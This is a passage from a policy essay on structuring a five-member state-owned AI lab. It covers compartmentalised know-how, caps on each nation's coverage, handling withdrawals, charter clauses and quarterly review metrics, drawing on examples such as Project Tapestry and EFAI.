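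No member can then stop another's post-training. A member that leaves keeps the current base model, so the arrangement suits only a lab that would have given every member the weights anyway. If the joint stages use pairs, the departing member's nationals know 12 of the 30 joint compartments and would have to re-create the other 18 to build a successor on their own. The main drawback is duplicated work, because five national groups of 40 each do the post-training and evaluation that the 200 people used to do together.

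The members will also argue about the data mix. The small-model experiments described earlier suggest that a member whose specialty is too rare in the pretraining text may not be able to fix this in its own country, so all five will want a vote on the mix.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* is an early trial of a similar idea. The alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants partners to train a shared base model and build "sovereign derivatives" that they fully own. In the project's first results, published on 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging weights without moving their training data.

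When one site dropped out, the others continued training from the latest update they had received. This is encouraging for a lab worried about members leaving, although a departing site would keep the weights it had already received. With the same total training, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse, so joint pretraining across borders needs frequent exchanges. The Indian site also had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its updates. Members with very different machines won't be equally useful to one another, even if a treaty gives them equal rights.

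Tapestry also found that further pretraining on culturally grounded data changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A government that hopes to give the shared model a national character at home may be disappointed, though other kinds of post-training might work better. These trials are small, and the project is reporting its own results. AI Alliance expects a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it has the computing, data and money.

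### Mixed teams with a few closed compartments

Mixed teams can do most of the work while only a small permanent staff may enter the most valuable compartments. This combination suits a lab in which a few methods are worth more than all the rest. The lab hires the permanent staff itself, on long contracts and one pay scale, and the treaty gives no government a right to recall them. Members nominate the other employees and can recall them. EFAI could do this fairly easily because its lab will hire its own researchers.

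Suppose the settings that keep a large pretraining run stable are in a closed compartment. The mixed team sends in the network's design, a description of the dataset and the planned size of the run. The permanent staff return a ready-to-start job, and later send progress scores and warnings of trouble. The settings, the code that selects them, the records of failed runs and any logs kept by AI agents stay inside the compartment. The permanent staff also have to administer the machines that run the job, because ordinary administrators could read the settings there.

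Permanent staff still have passports and families, so their governments may be able to put pressure on them. The lab should therefore calculate coverage twice, once for people whom a government can recall and once for all its nationals. In the example, coverage is 36% for recallable people. For all nationals, it is 46% if every closed compartment includes people from all five members, which is just over the 45% cap. Hiring from only three members for each closed compartment lowers this to 42%, and the work can continue if one of those governments persuades its people to leave.

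The lab could also pay departing permanent staff to wait a year before joining another developer. By then, the methods they know would be well behind the newest ones. But the wait is binding only where courts will enforce it, and a home government that wants their help might stop its courts from doing so.

### Modules with a second member shadowing

If the members insist on owning stages and hosting them at home, the lab can assign a second member to shadow the owner of an important stage. The owner shares everything with the second member, including code, settings and records of failed runs, and gives it a quarter of the small experiments to run. The other members receive only the handover.

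Choosing which stage each member shadows is hard. C shouldn't shadow post-training and D shouldn't shadow pretraining, because either would then know how to do both main parts of the training. C and D also shouldn't shadow evaluation, and E shouldn't shadow pretraining or post-training, because they would then be judging their own work. That leaves only data and training systems for C, D and E, so they can't each shadow a different stage.

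The lab can avoid this problem by leaving data and evaluation without shadows, since backups there aren't worthwhile according to the earlier calculation. A could shadow pretraining, B post-training and E training systems. A, B and E would then have a coverage of 40%, and C and D 20%. One drawback is that B, which hosts the main data centre, would also learn how to turn a base checkpoint into a finished model.

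If this lab used national modules with fully capable shadows and a second data centre, it would lose about 3.8 months of work a year to waiting, backup work and exits. With paired mixed teams and a second data centre, it would lose about 2.6. But a member that left to build its own complete lab would need ten months to fill its gaps after leaving shadowed modules, compared with six after leaving paired teams. Members that fear a new rival more than a slow lab might reasonably accept the extra delay.

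### When the choice changes

With ten members instead of five, a lab can meet limits on coverage more easily, but more members might leave. If each has a 5% yearly chance of leaving, the chance that at least two leave within five years is about 70%, compared with 32% for a lab of five. A ten-member lab should therefore use mixed teams with three holders per compartment, which still requires a coverage of only 30%. Modules become less attractive because the lab would have to split its five stages to give every member a module. EFAI may face this situation because its consortium is to be open to more states.

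If the yearly exit chance is 2%, backup teams use more time than they save. Even in pretraining, where they help most, they would save 0.2 months a year and use 0.24. Limits on coverage also matter less. A member with 88% coverage and a 2% chance of leaving has an expected leakage of about 1.8% of the compartments a year, slightly less than a paired member with a 5% chance of leaving. The founders could then drop pairing and restrict only the most valuable compartments.

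They need good reason to believe the 2% figure, though, because even that implies a 40% chance that at least one of five members leaves within five years. Founders who are unsure should start with the tighter limits and relax them later, since the lab can widen access at any time but can't make people forget what they have learned.

If B dominates the lab, for example by paying for most of it, it is unlikely to accept a 40% cap. If it insists on knowing everything, the lab can make B the universal backup described earlier and divide the compartments among the other four members. If B leaves, those four still know everything between them, although each compartment has only one holder. They would also need a data centre outside B's territory and enough key shares to open the weights without B. If B refuses this arrangement and keeps its core work to its own nationals, the others are suppliers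 to a national module, much as Snecma was with the CFM56, and should pay no more than that role is worth.

If the members regard one partner as a rival, they should give it one module and mix the other four members' nationals everywhere else. The rival then knows 20% of the compartments. For two members to know each compartment, including the rival's, the other four must know an average of 45% of them, so protecting against one partner leaves the members more exposed to the rest. The rival's module should produce something the others can check, such as a set of expert examples. If they would have to redo the work to trust it, they would be better off without that partner.

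### Charter clauses

The founders have to put these choices into a binding agreement. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, a 2025 study of 14 open language-model projects, reports that projects involving several research institutes typically divide authority through joint partnership agreements. A lab owned by states needs a more extensive agreement, particularly on withdrawal.

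Abecassis and colleagues want an agreement to protect the intellectual property that members bring and to share what they develop together, including industrial secrets. They don't discuss what happens to those secrets when a member leaves. Forethought's draft treaty gives the organisation ownership of everything it develops, but it has no exit clause either. Forethought's plan requires the founders to agree separately to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard. Without it, the United States could make all of these decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty, if only the founders held voting shares.

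A state that has left can ignore its promises, so each clause should depend on something the lab still controls. The figures below are suggestions for the five-member lab.

| Subject | Clause | How the lab enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No member's nationals may know more than 45% of the compartments by value | The access system rejects additions above the cap |
| Holders | Every compartment needs working staff from at least two members | The board approves no large training run until it has them |
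| Withdrawal | A leaver gives 12 months' notice, loses access at once and keeps delivering its share of the work | The lab keeps its deposit if it stops |
| Models | A leaver keeps the models it already has a licence for, but receives no newer ones | The remaining members hold the keys |
| Joint secrets | The lab owns them, and a leaver may not pass them on | A breach ends the leaver's licences and support |
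| Host's orders | If a host bars some members' nationals, all access at that site stops | The lab keeps key shares and a second site outside the host's control |
| Amendments | Four of the five members must agree | The treaty sets no lower threshold for any clause |

The rule on holders borrows from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which suggests that an AI project run by the US government should have a board with legal authority to approve or reject new training runs. In a joint lab, that power would give every member a reason to keep the others within the limits, but it would also let a member block a run by withdrawing its staff from one compartment. The board should therefore be able to suspend the rule for six months if four of the five members agree.

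EFAI's founders still have time to write such clauses, because Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. If EFAI achieves its stated ambition of open science, it will need fewer rules about secrets but will still need rules about computing, staff and withdrawal.

### What to review each quarter

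Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever computing rises by a set amount or a model shows a capability on an agreed list. She is writing about dangerous models, but the same timing would suit a joint lab, since larger runs and new capabilities can change how valuable a compartment is. She also separates the people who measure risks from those who manage them, and sets reporting thresholds well below the level at which work must stop. The table applies that idea to four figures.

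| Figure | How to count it | Warning | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding count | Members whose nationals did the work in the past six months | Two members, one of them with only one such person | One member |
| Coverage by member | Value of all compartments its nationals know or have known | 42% | 45% |
| Blocked tasks | Share of tasks that wait for vetting, and the average wait | 25% | 30% for two quarters |
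| Roles by nationality | Stage heads and sensitive roles, compared with each member's share of staff | No stage head for one year | No stage head for two years |

Correcting one figure can worsen another. Suppose A's only working expert in a compartment resigns and the lab trains a replacement from C. The holding count recovers, but C's coverage rises by two percentage points, while A's stays the same because its former expert still knows the method. A member that starts at 40% can take over two compartments this way before a third breaks the 45% cap, so the lab should look first for a replacement from A. The yearly review of compartment values will also free some room under the cap as old methods lose value.

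If blocked tasks stay above 30%, paired mixed teams have lost their speed advantage over modules. Before reorganising, staff should find out which compartments cause most of the waiting, because one badly drawn boundary may account for much of it. They can agree in advance on summaries that need no review, or merge two compartments that people constantly need together. A merger would give holders of either compartment access to both, so the lab has to recalculate coverage before approving it.
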